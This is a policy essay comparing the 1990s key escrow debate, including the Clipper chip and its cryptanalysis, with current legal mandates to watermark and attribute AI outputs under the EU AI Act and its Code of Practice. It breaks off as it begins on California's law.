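# Do mandates to attribute AI outputs repeat the mistakes of key escrow?

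## Key escrow, AI output attribution and what is being compared

Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that authorised officials can decrypt messages. The United States government proposed it in the 1990s, security researchers argued that it would make everyone's communications less safe, and the government eventually dropped it. Output attribution means establishing which AI system, provider, model, account or person a piece of content came from. Laws now require AI providers to mark what their systems produce, and some proposals would let investigators trace a mark back to the user. Critics of such rules can cite the old case against escrow, because in both policies a government tells technology companies to build in a capability that serves someone other than the user. It is not obvious how much of that case applies to AI.

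### Keys, escrow and exceptional access

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key is a long, unguessable number. The scrambling method can be public because the secrecy depends only on the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries the messages cannot read them. Apple's Advanced Data Protection applies the same idea to stored files. It keeps the keys to an iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot open the account even when it receives a lawful request (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

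Key escrow gives a third party a copy of an encryption key. For example, a messaging app that creates a key for two users' conversation would also give a copy to an agency or a company. Police who have intercepted the encrypted messages could then take a court order to the holder, get the copy and read the conversation without either user knowing.

Exceptional access is any built-in means for officials to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Key escrow is one kind. Another is a rule that a provider must always be able to decrypt its customers' files, even if no outside body holds a key. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Keys Under Doormats*, list "golden key" and "back door" as popular names for exceptional access.

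### From the Clipper chip to late 2026

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a government-designed encryption chip for telephones. Each chip had its own key. Two federal agencies would each hold half of it, and investigators with legal authority could join the halves. Adoption was formally voluntary. Whittaker (2024) recalls in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* that the cryptographer Matt Blaze broke the design within months of the specification's publication, and that a series of plans for company-run escrow followed under changing names. The government abandoned Clipper, and in 1999 it lifted most of its controls on the export of strong encryption.

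The 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) imposed a narrower duty, which outlasted key escrow. It requires American telephone carriers to make their networks open to wiretaps but does not cover messaging services.

Around 2015, police and political leaders in the United States and Britain asked for access again, arguing that encryption was spreading and investigators were "going dark". *Keys Under Doormats* (Neumann, 2015), written by fifteen computer scientists and security experts including Bellovin, answered that such access would do more damage than it would have twenty years earlier. The paper also cited a 1992 warning from an FBI unit that within three years investigators would be able to understand at most 40% of wiretaps. Escrow was never adopted, yet by 2015 the police had better means of surveillance than before. That record counts against the forecast,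 though it does not show that encryption does not hinder investigators at all.

Britain has since gone furthest in pressing a single company. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain the ability to give access to data. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one, and that February Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. Much of what followed was secret, but the three judges who heard the dispute, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), set out the sequence. In August 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported a new order, issued in September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*, the new order covered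 only UK users. Apple began a second legal challenge in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that a notice exists, which the government had refused to do for almost two years. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The government, quoted by Martin, argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different.

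Canada is close to enacting Bill C-22, which its Senate passed by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026 and returned to the House of Commons with amendments. Senators had first rejected, by 49 votes to 13, a clause that would have barred the government from using one part of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken encryption. Geist, a critic of the bill, reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* (2026) that its supporters called the clause both redundant and harmful to police work. He adds that the drafters modelled the decryption provision on CALEA and then extended it to the messaging services that Congress had left out. Canadian officials deny that the bill requires back doors. According to the summary of their briefing notes in *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026), providers may decline any requirement that would introduce a systemic vulnerability. Signal,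 the encrypted messaging service, has told both chambers that it would leave the country rather than compromise its product.

The European Union's dispute concerns scanning for child sexual abuse material. In the version that alarms cryptographers, called client-side scanning, software on the phone would inspect a message before encrypting it, and nobody would copy a key. An interim law lets providers scan messages voluntarily until April 2028. It exempts end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Accounts of the permanent law conflict. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a community news digest based on press reports and leaked records, concluded that negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. But on 1 December, 594 researchers signed an open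 letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), that called the newest text ambiguous on that point. Negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported that they were still divided on important questions the week before.

So the encryption debate is still live, and "the mistakes of key escrow" is the critics' verdict. Several governments plainly do not share it.

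### Marking what an AI system produces

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI system places in its output while generating it. A language model, for example, writes by choosing each next word from several plausible candidates. The system can use a secret key to divide those candidates, in a way that looks random, into favoured and unfavoured words, and then choose favoured words slightly more often than it otherwise would. This bias is undetectable in a single word but becomes detectable over a few hundred. A detector is software that uses the right key to identify which words the system would have favoured, count them, and report whether there are more than chance would explain. Because the test is statistical, a detector will sometimes flag text that a person wrote unaided.

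A watermark key lets its holder recognise a pattern, and usually also produce one. Unlike an encryption key, it does not hide a message.

With signed metadata, the provider attaches a cryptographically signed record of how the file was made, so that anyone can check who issued the record and whether someone has altered it since. C2PA is the main standard. Unlike a watermark, the record is separate from the content itself, so a screenshot of a signed image does not include it.

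Both methods assume that the provider controls the system that generates the output. This assumption fails for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it, including any part that adds a mark.

Attribution also varies in how much it reveals. One kind of mark on an AI-generated photograph of a politician shows only that an AI system made the picture. A more detailed mark identifies the company and the model. A mark could also include an account number, which the company can match to an email address and a payment card. People call all of these "attribution", but an objection to the last may not apply to the first.

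### The argument by analogy

In its simplest form the argument has three steps:

1. Key escrow failed because it had certain features.
2. Mandates to attribute AI outputs have the same features.
3. Attribution mandates will therefore fail too.

Saying that key escrow "failed" can mean that governments gave it up or that researchers showed it would have been dangerous to build. The danger need not be why governments gave it up. Neumann and his co-authors write that internet companies resisted escrow because of its expense and governance problems as well as its risks. Whittaker gives more weight to money. Internet commerce needed strong encryption, so powerful companies wanted what the activists wanted. She suspects, though she admits she has no hard proof, that the security services were able to concede because the same companies were collecting so much data that officials could ask for. If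 she is right, escrow's political defeat is weak evidence about what will happen to attribution mandates, because the commercial interests may differ. The researchers' arguments about what would have gone wrong with escrow might still apply to attribution.

The second step needs more than a resemblance. Both policies concentrate a secret, but losing it causes different kinds of harm. A thief who steals an escrowed key can read private messages, while one who steals a watermark key can forge marks or learn to remove them. The third step doesn't follow directly from the second either, because an escrow system that leaks only once may do irreparable damage, whereas a label that works on most content most of the time could still be worth having.

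Six features carry most of the weight in the case against escrow, and each one raises its own question about attribution.

1. Concentrated secrets. Keys that open everything attract thieves, and a successful thief gets everything the police could get. Bellovin adds a point about frequency: a company may be able to protect a key it uses tens of times a year to sign software, but officials would need a golden key tens of times a day or more. A watermark key is in use every time the system generates something, which puts it at the busy end of that scale.

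2. Added complexity. New functions interact with old ones and open holes that nobody planned. An attribution scheme adds machinery too, but it is unclear whether a fault there would endanger anything beyond the mark itself.

3. Evasion. Opponents of escrow argued that determined criminals would simply use encryption without it. Technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, disputed this in 2018, and Martin summarises their view that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew of an access scheme. For attribution, the matching worry is that the people whose outputs matter most will strip the mark or use an open-weight model.

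4. Misuse by those with access. Officials and company staff may turn a lawful power to other ends. A mark that shows only AI origin offers them little to misuse, and one that leads to an account offers a good deal more.

5. Demands from many governments. Bellovin expects that once one major country can bypass encryption, every other country will want the same. Neumann and his co-authors ask whether a British developer whose app has Chinese users must then open it to Chinese police. A provider that can trace outputs to users could face the same queue of requests.

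6. Secrecy that outsiders cannot check. Police use access mechanisms covertly, which makes them hard to test, and the British government would not even admit that its order to Apple existed. Watermark detectors raise a related problem if the provider keeps the key to itself, since nobody else can then measure how often the detector is wrong.

No widely cited work appears to make this whole comparison. The researchers who criticized key escrow were writing about access to data, and the technical literature on watermarks developed separately. Whittaker discusses both AI and the encryption fights of the 1990s in one speech, but she connects them through commercial surveillance, which the decade's policies encouraged and which now supplies AI companies with data. She is also wary of arguing from that decade, and calls "crypto wars 2.0" an easy but inaccurate label for recent attacks on encryption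 because the companies involved now watch people on a scale that was unimaginable in the 1990s.

The most obvious objection to the analogy is that escrow exposes private content, while attribution labels content that already exists. Reading the mark on a published image reveals nothing about its maker's correspondence. But the critics of escrow were concerned with more than the reading of messages. Neumann and his co-authors applied their analysis to any access built for the police, whether or not the data was encrypted. One of their examples is Google's database of surveillance targets, which Chinese agents broke into, presumably to find out whom the Americans were watching. A provider whose marks carry account numbers would hold a similar database, linking pieces of writing to the people who generated them.

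## Why key escrow was rejected

In 1997, when the American government was promoting company-run escrow, Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and security engineers assessed the idea in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They concluded that such systems would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. All eleven later signed *Keys Under Doormats*, which extended the analysis to messaging apps and smartphones. Most of the technical case against escrow comes from these two reports.

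Both groups kept to technical questions. The 1997 group did not address whether a government ought to have this power, and Neumann and his co-authors wrote that they did not object to police carrying out lawful surveillance orders. Neither group claimed to have proved escrow impossible. Abelson and colleagues accepted that someone might run a particular system fairly securely, but expected this to often cost users a great deal.

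The argument against key escrow starts from what officials asked for. The police wanted access to both live communications and stored files, without the user's knowledge, within two hours of a request at any time of day, and in nearly every encryption product in the world. Any system that met those demands would have to keep very sensitive keys quickly available, no matter who held them or how the system was designed. Most of the predicted risks follow from keeping such sensitive keys so accessible.

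### How Clipper gave officials access

When two people with Clipper devices started an encrypted call, the devices agreed on a session key, an 80-bit number for that call alone. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, described its three parts:

- a 32-bit serial number for the chip
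- the 80-bit session key, which the chip had encrypted with a permanent "unit key" of its own
- a 16-bit checksum, a short value that depended partly on the session key and let the receiving chip detect tampering

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" shared by all compatible chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it received a field that passed the checksum test.

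To listen in, investigators recorded the call and the field, then decrypted the field with the family key. That gave them the chip's serial number, but the session key was still encrypted. They sent the serial number and proof of legal authority to two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Each agent released one component of that chip's unit key. Investigators combined the components to decrypt the session key, which they then used to decrypt the call.

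Each key component was useless without the other. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required each one to be at least 80 bits long, as long as the unit key itself. According to Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today*, the programming equipment generated a random component K₁ for each unit key K and computed K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Combining K₁ and K₂ in the same way gives K back. K₁ alone reveals nothing about K, because for each of the 2⁸⁰ possible unit keys there is a K₂ that would fit.

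The government classified both the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, and the details of the access field. Denning and Smid explained that otherwise anyone could have copied a strong algorithm and left out the access feature.

### The sixteen-bit checksum

Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know what stopped a user from using the encryption without sending a usable field. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave him prototype cards containing a related chip, and he tested them through their ordinary interface.

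The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify that the session key inside the field was genuine. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender's computer could test random strings on its own card until one passed. The recipient's chip would accept that string, and investigators who opened it would find meaningless numbers. Each test took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take roughly 42 minutes.

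That is far too long to wait before a phone call, but it might be tolerable for an email or a stored file. NIST stressed the delay in its June 1994 reply, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to a mailing list as *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. NIST also pointed out, as Blaze had, that nobody could use the technique to read other people's messages.

The designers had known the checksum was short. According to NIST, equipment makers had at first wanted no checksum, because a noisy line can corrupt a field that has to arrive intact. They agreed to one provided that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The serial number had grown from 25 bits to 32 to allow for several manufacturers, which left 16 bits for the checksum.

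Blaze thought a checksum of 32 or 64 bits would have defeated his search. But adding one would have required either enlarging the field, which meant re-engineering many components, or shortening something else in it. Denning and Smid reported that production cards would instead count faulty fields and might lock up after too many. Blaze had considered this too, and objected that anyone who could inject noise into a line would then be able to disable an honest user's card.

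One researcher could defeat the access feature of a system designed by the NSA, and the obvious repairs had drawbacks of their own. But the finding is narrower than its fame suggests, because the flaw interfered only with wiretapping. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) later judged that escrow would probably have failed even with a sturdier mechanism.

### What a stolen key would open

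Critics worried more about theft, because an escrow agent would hold the keys to its customers' most valued communications in one place. Abelson and colleagues warned that in many designs, a thief who stole a single key could unlock much or all of a company's data. Engineers normally protect such a key by keeping it offline or dividing it among several people, but a two-hour deadline makes both difficult.

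The same group considered theft from an escrow agent far worse than theft from a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns which public key. A thief who steals an authority's secret key can forge certificates, but one who steals an escrow agent's secrets may be able to read the messages of every user who relied on that agent. The group also saw no justification for escrowing the keys that people use to sign documents, because anyone with a copy could impersonate the owner. A watermark key resembles a signing key in this respect.

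Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of making a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. Suppose a spy records a company's encrypted traffic for five years and then breaks into its server. Under the older method, the sender encrypts each conversation's key with the recipient's long-lasting public key and sends it with the message, so a spy who steals the matching private key can read all five years. With forward secrecy, the two devices negotiate a temporary key for each conversation and use their long-lasting keys only to prove who they are. The spy finds no old conversation keys on the server and can read only what passes between the break-in and its discovery.

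An escrow system must be able to recover those deleted keys. In a common proposal, each message carries a second copy of the conversation's key, encrypted for the escrow agent. If the agent's private key leaks, anyone who recorded the traffic can decrypt it, back to the day that key came into use. Clipper had the same weakness within each device. AT&T's telephone unit negotiated a new session key for each call, but the access field contained that key encrypted under a unit key that never changed.

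Neumann and his co-authors concluded that every known method of third-party escrow is incompatible with forward secrecy. But they said the damage depends on how far back the police want to look, so if they want to look back one year, one year of data is at risk. A government that gave up access to past messages would reduce the danger, but anyone who stole the keys could still read messages sent after the theft.

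Escrow could also let a thief forge messages. Many modern systems use one temporary key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. Anyone who obtained that key from an escrow agent could write messages that appeared to come from the original sender.

The conflict with forward secrecy follows from how these systems work, but how likely a thief is to reach the keys is a matter of judgement, and critics had to argue from other break-ins. In 2011 intruders stole the secret starting values behind RSA's security tokens, which many organisations used for logging in. Shortly before the 2015 report, others took personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, and numerous federal agencies lost sensitive data because they had relied on that one office. These cases show that well-resourced institutions lose valuable secrets, but not how often a purpose-built escrow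 agent would lose them.

### Complexity and secrecy

Abelson and colleagues expected any escrow system to contain flaws that would let outsiders in. Good encryption is hard to build even without an access feature, and very small changes often break it. They expected scale to make the problem worse, counting over 800 encryption products and over 17,000 American law enforcement agencies, and citing an estimate of 100 million internet users by 2000.

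They also listed what an escrow agent would have to do for each request. It would have to confirm that the officer and the court order were genuine, and that the order named the right user and was still in date. It would then have to recover the key, send it securely and log the transaction, all within two hours. Someone who stole an officer's own signing key could use it to request other people's keys.

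By 2015 there was better evidence. Neumann and his co-authors reported that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to comply with wiretap mandates, it found security problems in every switch submitted. In 2010 an IBM researcher showed that Cisco's published design for lawful interception on internet networks was insecure, and several European carriers had already installed insecure versions. Export controls in the 1990s had forced companies to offer foreign customers deliberately weak encryption, which some websites still supported two decades later for visitors with old software. None of these was an escrow system, but in each case a government requirement made a communications product less secure, so complexity is the premise with the most direct support.

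Covert use makes such flaws harder to find. It also removes a safeguard, because the key's owner, who has the strongest reason to notice misuse, would never learn of a request. The government tried to compensate with Clipper by letting outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine the classified algorithm. They reported no significant risk that it contained a trapdoor. But the flaw Blaze found was in the access field around the algorithm, and he found it because the NSA had let him experiment with a working device.

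### Who would use an escrowed product

Clipper was to stay voluntary. In the Federal Register notice that accompanied the standard, NIST told objectors that the administration would not propose laws limiting other encryption. Critics asked why a criminal would choose a product that the government had announced it could decrypt. In the reply that Ferguson forwarded, NIST conceded that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would most likely use a device without escrow or encrypt the call a second time.

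The scheme makes more sense as a plan that relied on compatibility. If most telephones had come with Clipper, a criminal would have needed a compatible device to have an encrypted call with an ordinary business. Denning and Smid therefore worried more about altered devices that could still communicate with normal ones than about private systems that could not. Blaze agreed that private systems threatened the programme less, unless they came to outnumber the approved devices.

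A different difficulty with a compulsory scheme is that people could evade it. Neumann and his co-authors expected American criminals to buy software from countries that did not cooperate, such as Russia. If an app decided which government to serve by checking the user's location, the user could fake the location. To stop this, a state would have to block unapproved apps at its borders or make using them a crime. This shows that a determined person could escape, but neither group estimated how many offenders would do so. An access scheme could miss the most careful criminals and still catch many others, which is roughly what the officials at GCHQ were relying on.

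### Insiders and other governments

The people who run an escrow system can abuse it without breaking in. Abelson and colleagues listed ideology, greed and blackmail as motives, and added that a national police force might use its access to help its own country's companies. In the clearest example in *Keys Under Doormats*, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges, journalists and business leaders. The motive seems to have been money, possibly through blackmail. The case involved telephone lines rather than escrowed keys, but much the same kind of people would run an escrow system.

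Neumann and his co-authors called jurisdiction perhaps the greatest obstacle to key escrow. They asked who would hold the key to a message between the United States and China, and whether one government could open the message alone or both would have to agree. Requiring phones to carry a key for the country where they are sold doesn't solve this, because visitors' phones, which terrorism investigators are likely to want, would carry another country's key. Installing a local key at the border would give border guards everywhere a chance to install spyware too.

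In 2015, the only evidence for this forecast was a British plan for legislation and hints from China. Britain's later order to Apple supports the prediction that more governments would ask for access, but it doesn't show whether they could ever agree on shared rules.

### Two wiretap systems turned against their owners

From August 2004 to March 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 Vodafone Greece customers, including the prime minister, his wife and the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice. In *The Athens Affair*, Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the method from technical documents and testimony to a parliamentary committee.

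Ericsson made Vodafone's telephone switches and divided lawful interception between two pieces of software. A component inside the switch copied calls and sent them to the police. A separate management program let operators enter court orders and kept a list of them, so an auditor could compare the active taps with the orders. An upgrade in early 2003 put the copying component on Vodafone's switches, but Vodafone had not bought the management program.

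The intruders patched 29 blocks of the switches' code. Their software started the copying directly, sent the copies to mobile phones they controlled, and hid both itself and the list of tapped numbers from Vodafone's technicians. In January 2005 some text messages failed to arrive, and Vodafone asked Ericsson why. Five weeks later Ericsson found the unauthorised software by accident. By this timeline the tapping lasted about seven months, although Neumann and his co-authors say it lasted ten.

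The case is good evidence that a dormant interception feature is dangerous, even for a company that never asked for one. It is weaker evidence about escrow, because the intruders stole no escrowed keys and the calls they copied were unencrypted inside Vodafone's network. A defender of lawful access can also reasonably blame the missing management program. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis, 2007) noted that Blaze took the case as proof that interception interfaces attract abuse. Bellovin made the same point but also stressed logging and procedure, both of which Spinellis and his colleague had found badly lacking.

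The American case is larger and easier to misread. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese hacking group, which investigators call Salt Typhoon, had broken into telephone companies. A month later the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that police had requested under court orders. Chinese officials denied the accusations, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

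The hackers reached the wiretap systems required by CALEA, the 1994 American law, but had not necessarily entered the networks through them, according to a senior FBI official in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. Wiretap data was one target among several in a campaign that had by then reached around 80 providers in the United States and abroad.

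Salt Typhoon, like the break-in at Google's database of surveillance targets, supports the premise that access systems attract spies, but it gives little support to the stronger claim that the access mandate caused the break-ins. Neither break-in involved escrowed keys. Fortune (2024) reported that the official advice to telephone companies after Salt Typhoon included using more encryption.

Neumann and his co-authors argued in 2015 that weaknesses in wiretap systems would have done more harm if key escrow had been widespread. Whether that is right depends on what escrowed encryption is compared with. An intruder who reached only the telephone network could not have read calls encrypted with escrowed keys, so those calls would have been safer than the unencrypted calls in Greece. NIST also used unencrypted calls as the comparison in 1994, pointing out that most Americans' phone calls had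 minimal protection of any kind. The critics compared escrowed encryption with ordinary encryption, which was quickly becoming cheap. Their comparison is more relevant to any recent proposal, because by 2015 companies already offered strong encryption to millions of people, and an access mandate would have weakened it.

### Proposals to repair escrow

Denning and Smid gave the fullest defence of Clipper's safeguards. Smid managed the programme, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Technicians programmed the chips in a room built for classified work, and officers from both escrow agents had to be present. The officers carried the key components away on separate disks in tamper-evident packaging and stored them in safes that took two people to open. Staff logged every release, and the Department of Justice would audit the logs. A corrupt official at one agency could therefore do little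 alone. Denning and Smid considered the remaining risk of unauthorised access negligible, but did not assess how well the safeguards would work.

Abelson and colleagues accepted that splitting keys can reduce the risk of theft. They objected that it at least doubles the cost of running the agents, and that the components still have to come together somewhere. Both the equipment that assembles them and the complete key then become targets.

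The government's plan to automate key release could also have made the keys harder to protect. Under the 1994 procedures, officers from each escrow agency would have carried the key components to the police by hand. The planned final version would send them electronically, with a goal of two hours from request to decryption. Denning and Smid expected encrypted links and automatic logs to provide the security that couriers and safes had provided. They might have, but stealing many keys is much harder when they are on floppy disks in a safe than when a networked computer releases them on request.

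Cryptographers also tried to design better schemes, such as fair cryptosystems, in which users divide their own private keys among several trustees. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung found attacks on Clipper, on fair cryptosystems and on a software-based scheme from the company TIS. They then suggested ways to design escrow systems with the desired properties, so not every specialist who broke these schemes thought the problem hopeless.

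In 2018 the US National Academies published a set of questions for judging any access proposal, without recommending for or against access. In 2019 a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, suggested a narrower aim, which was to set aside messages in transit and concentrate on phones that the police had already seized. This removes much of the danger, because anyone using the phone maker's access key, including a thief, would also need the phone itself and so could not secretly listen to a whole population.

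Neumann and his co-authors had examined this narrower case in 2015 and still objected. The maker would need to reliably recognise thousands of police agencies around the world. It would also have to tie each unlocking to one device, or an unscrupulous agency could ask for the keys to phones it had no right to hold. Hardware mistakes are expensive, and sometimes impossible, to correct. Requiring the police to send phones back to the maker would avoid some of these problems, but the maker would still have to guard powerful keys for years.

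They conceded, however, that many companies already keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and that this works tolerably well inside one organisation or a well-regulated industry in one country. Their objection to phone access is therefore mostly about scale and jurisdiction. It is serious, but less decisive than the conflict between escrow and forward secrecy in messaging.

### How the policy ended

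The government's main tool in the 1990s was export control. American companies could sell strong encryption at home but needed an arms licence to sell it abroad. To encourage companies to adopt Clipper, the government made products that used it much easier to export. AT&T had already announced a telephone encryption device with no escrow when the government persuaded it to switch to Clipper. In return, officials agreed to buy a large number of the devices at over $1,000 each. According to Blaze, no other company produced a full Clipper product. He thought Clipper would have failed on economics alone, because it required a special chip while software was making encryption almost free.

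Neumann and his co-authors attribute the end of the escrow campaign, around 2000, to pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and resistance from American allies. They say export rules were relaxed because European countries had loosened theirs, American appeals courts had ruled against the controls, and commerce was coming to depend on electronic communication. They add that their 1997 findings helped policymakers decide against a mandate. That may be so, but with so many causes, the outcome doesn't show that officials accepted the technical argument.

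The predicted crisis in policing had also not happened. Blaze cited the official American wiretap report for 2010, which covered 3,194 cases. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them and got their evidence in all six. He said this was because investigators could usually find the unencrypted text, or the key, on a computer somewhere. The figures are weak evidence against the complaints that police make now. They omit wiretaps that police did not request because they expected to hear nothing useful, and they predate the widespread use of end-to-end encryption in messaging apps.

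Unlike key escrow, CALEA stayed in force, despite the flaws that the NSA found in the switches. Telephone companies had no equivalent of the software industry's export campaign. After Salt Typhoon, members of Congress called on the Federal Communications Commission to rework the rules, which it had last reviewed in 2005. Nextgov reported in December 2024 that the commission did not yet appear ready to start.

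## What current laws require an AI output to reveal

Critics of key escrow worried about what a thief or dishonest official could learn about people. Whether the same worry applies to AI marking depends first on what a mark contains, and current laws differ on what it must contain.

### Five levels of source

A law can require a mark, or the records behind it, to show any of five things:

1. That the content is AI-made.
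2. Which provider's system made it.
3. Which model or version made it.
4. Which account asked for it.
5. Which person was using that account.

The first three levels describe the machine. Even if a mark names the exact version of a product, the output could have come from anyone who used that version, which for a popular chatbot could be hundreds of millions of people. The fourth level narrows the source to a single customer's account. The fifth level, identifying the person, is harder because an account can be under a false name or shared by a whole office. It usually requires somebody to have checked an identity document, a phone number or a payment card.

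Several laws also require a content identifier, a number unique to each output. It is hard to place on the scale because what it reveals depends on the provider's records. A stranger can't learn anything about the user from the number alone, but if the provider logs which account generated each output, anyone with the log can use the number to find the account. Two files with similar marks can therefore expose their makers to very different degrees, and nobody can tell the difference by examining the files.

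### The European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. This is a first-level duty, as the mark does not have to identify the provider, the model or the user.

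Reed Smith (2026) reports that the final version of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempts translations, source code, short outputs and data exchanged between machines from the marking requirement.

The technical detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted. Signing it is voluntary, but Reed Smith warns that companies that don't sign may face more questions from regulators. In July the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code an adequate way to comply. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the Code sets the working rules for much of the industry.

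#### Two layers, and one for plain text

Signatories must mark most content with two layers. The first is signed metadata, a time-stamped record that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code does not name a standard for this, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the description. The second is an imperceptible watermark. The drafters asked for both because they judged that no single technique could yet meet the Act's tests of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. One layer is enough for certain closed devices, mainly instructional ones, that prevent output from leaving the device.

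Plain text also needs only one layer, a watermark, because a paragraph pasted into an email has no file to hold metadata. (Text inside a PDF or a Word document can hold metadata and needs both layers.) Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), which is roughly 150 English words. The drafters accept that watermarks may be less reliable in such text than in very long text, so they let a provider restrict its text detector to verified experts until better methods arrive.

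The text duty is demanding for the industry. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks by September 2025: Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but decided not to use it. Its stated concerns included false positives, stigma for non-native speakers who use the system legitimately, and how easily people could remove the mark. In a survey of its users, 30% said they would stop using ChatGPT if it watermarked its outputs. OpenAI has now signed a code that requires a text watermark. Commercial interest helped to defeat escrow, but the largest AI companies have accepted text watermarking, which at least one of them had rejected.

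#### What the Code adds about the source

The European Commission's Code requires signatories only to record an output's AI origin. It encourages them to add the names of the system and provider and the time of generation, and permits them to add the model and version.

In practice a reader will usually learn the provider's name anyway. Each signatory must offer a free detector that checks whether its own system made the content, so a positive result from OpenAI's detector, for example, points to OpenAI. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable, so that people need not try every company's detector in turn. They can do this in one of four ways:

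- a common access method that routes each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and others can join
- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost nearly identifies the provider. A shared detector could reveal that an output came from AI without revealing whose system produced it, but the Code does not require this. The Act therefore requires an output to reveal only that it came from AI, but the usual way of complying will also reveal the provider.

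The Code doesn't require a mark to contain an account number or a name, but it doesn't forbid them outright. It encourages signatories to put richer information in the metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If sensitive information is strictly necessary, or the user asks to include it, the provider must follow data protection law and should preferably keep it in a separate field.

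WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, had criticised the second draft for not addressing privacy in its section on signed metadata. It argued that data protection law alone was not enough, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in this context and signatories would follow different practices. The final wording partly addresses this criticism, but the Code uses "encouraged" to mean purely voluntary, so the binding protection is still the law that WITNESS thought insufficient.

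That gap matters more because of another provision, which requires signatories to include in the detection result any additional information that a watermark or metadata holds. As worded, a provider that chose to embed account numbers would have to show them to anyone who ran the detector. Data protection law would probably prevent this in most cases, but the Code leaves the provider to work that out.

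#### Logs and police access

Besides marking its outputs, a provider can store them, or short fingerprints of them, and search the store later. The Code makes this optional, although the first draft required it "where necessary", according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Signatories who choose it must log only outputs, give users control over what is stored and for how long, and securely delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The Code also states that it creates no general commitment to retain prompts or records of users' interactions. Key escrow, by contrast, would have made companies keep keys that they should have deleted under good security practice.

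Police get modest special access. Signatories must give law enforcement, regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups free, unlimited use of their detectors, including any text detector closed to the general public. An officer who runs a detector learns whether a particular company's system made a passage. To find out who typed the prompt, the officer would still need the company's account records and the legal authority to obtain them. Under Clipper, by contrast, the key components gave investigators access to the conversation itself.

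One clause of the Code does resemble escrow. If a signatory stops offering a detector it built and doesn't replace it, perhaps because the company is closing, it must give the detector to the market surveillance authorities (the national regulators who enforce the Act) so that they can still check old content. With some watermark designs, this would also give them the secret key. The Code requires confidentiality and security safeguards. Because the handover happens only when a provider withdraws its detector, the authorities would not routinely collect keys from working systems.

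### California

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect on 2 August 2026, requires more detail. The legislature enacted it in 2024 as SB 942, extended it in 2025 with AB 853, and then rewrote much of it in SB 1000, which took effect immediately on 30 September 2026.

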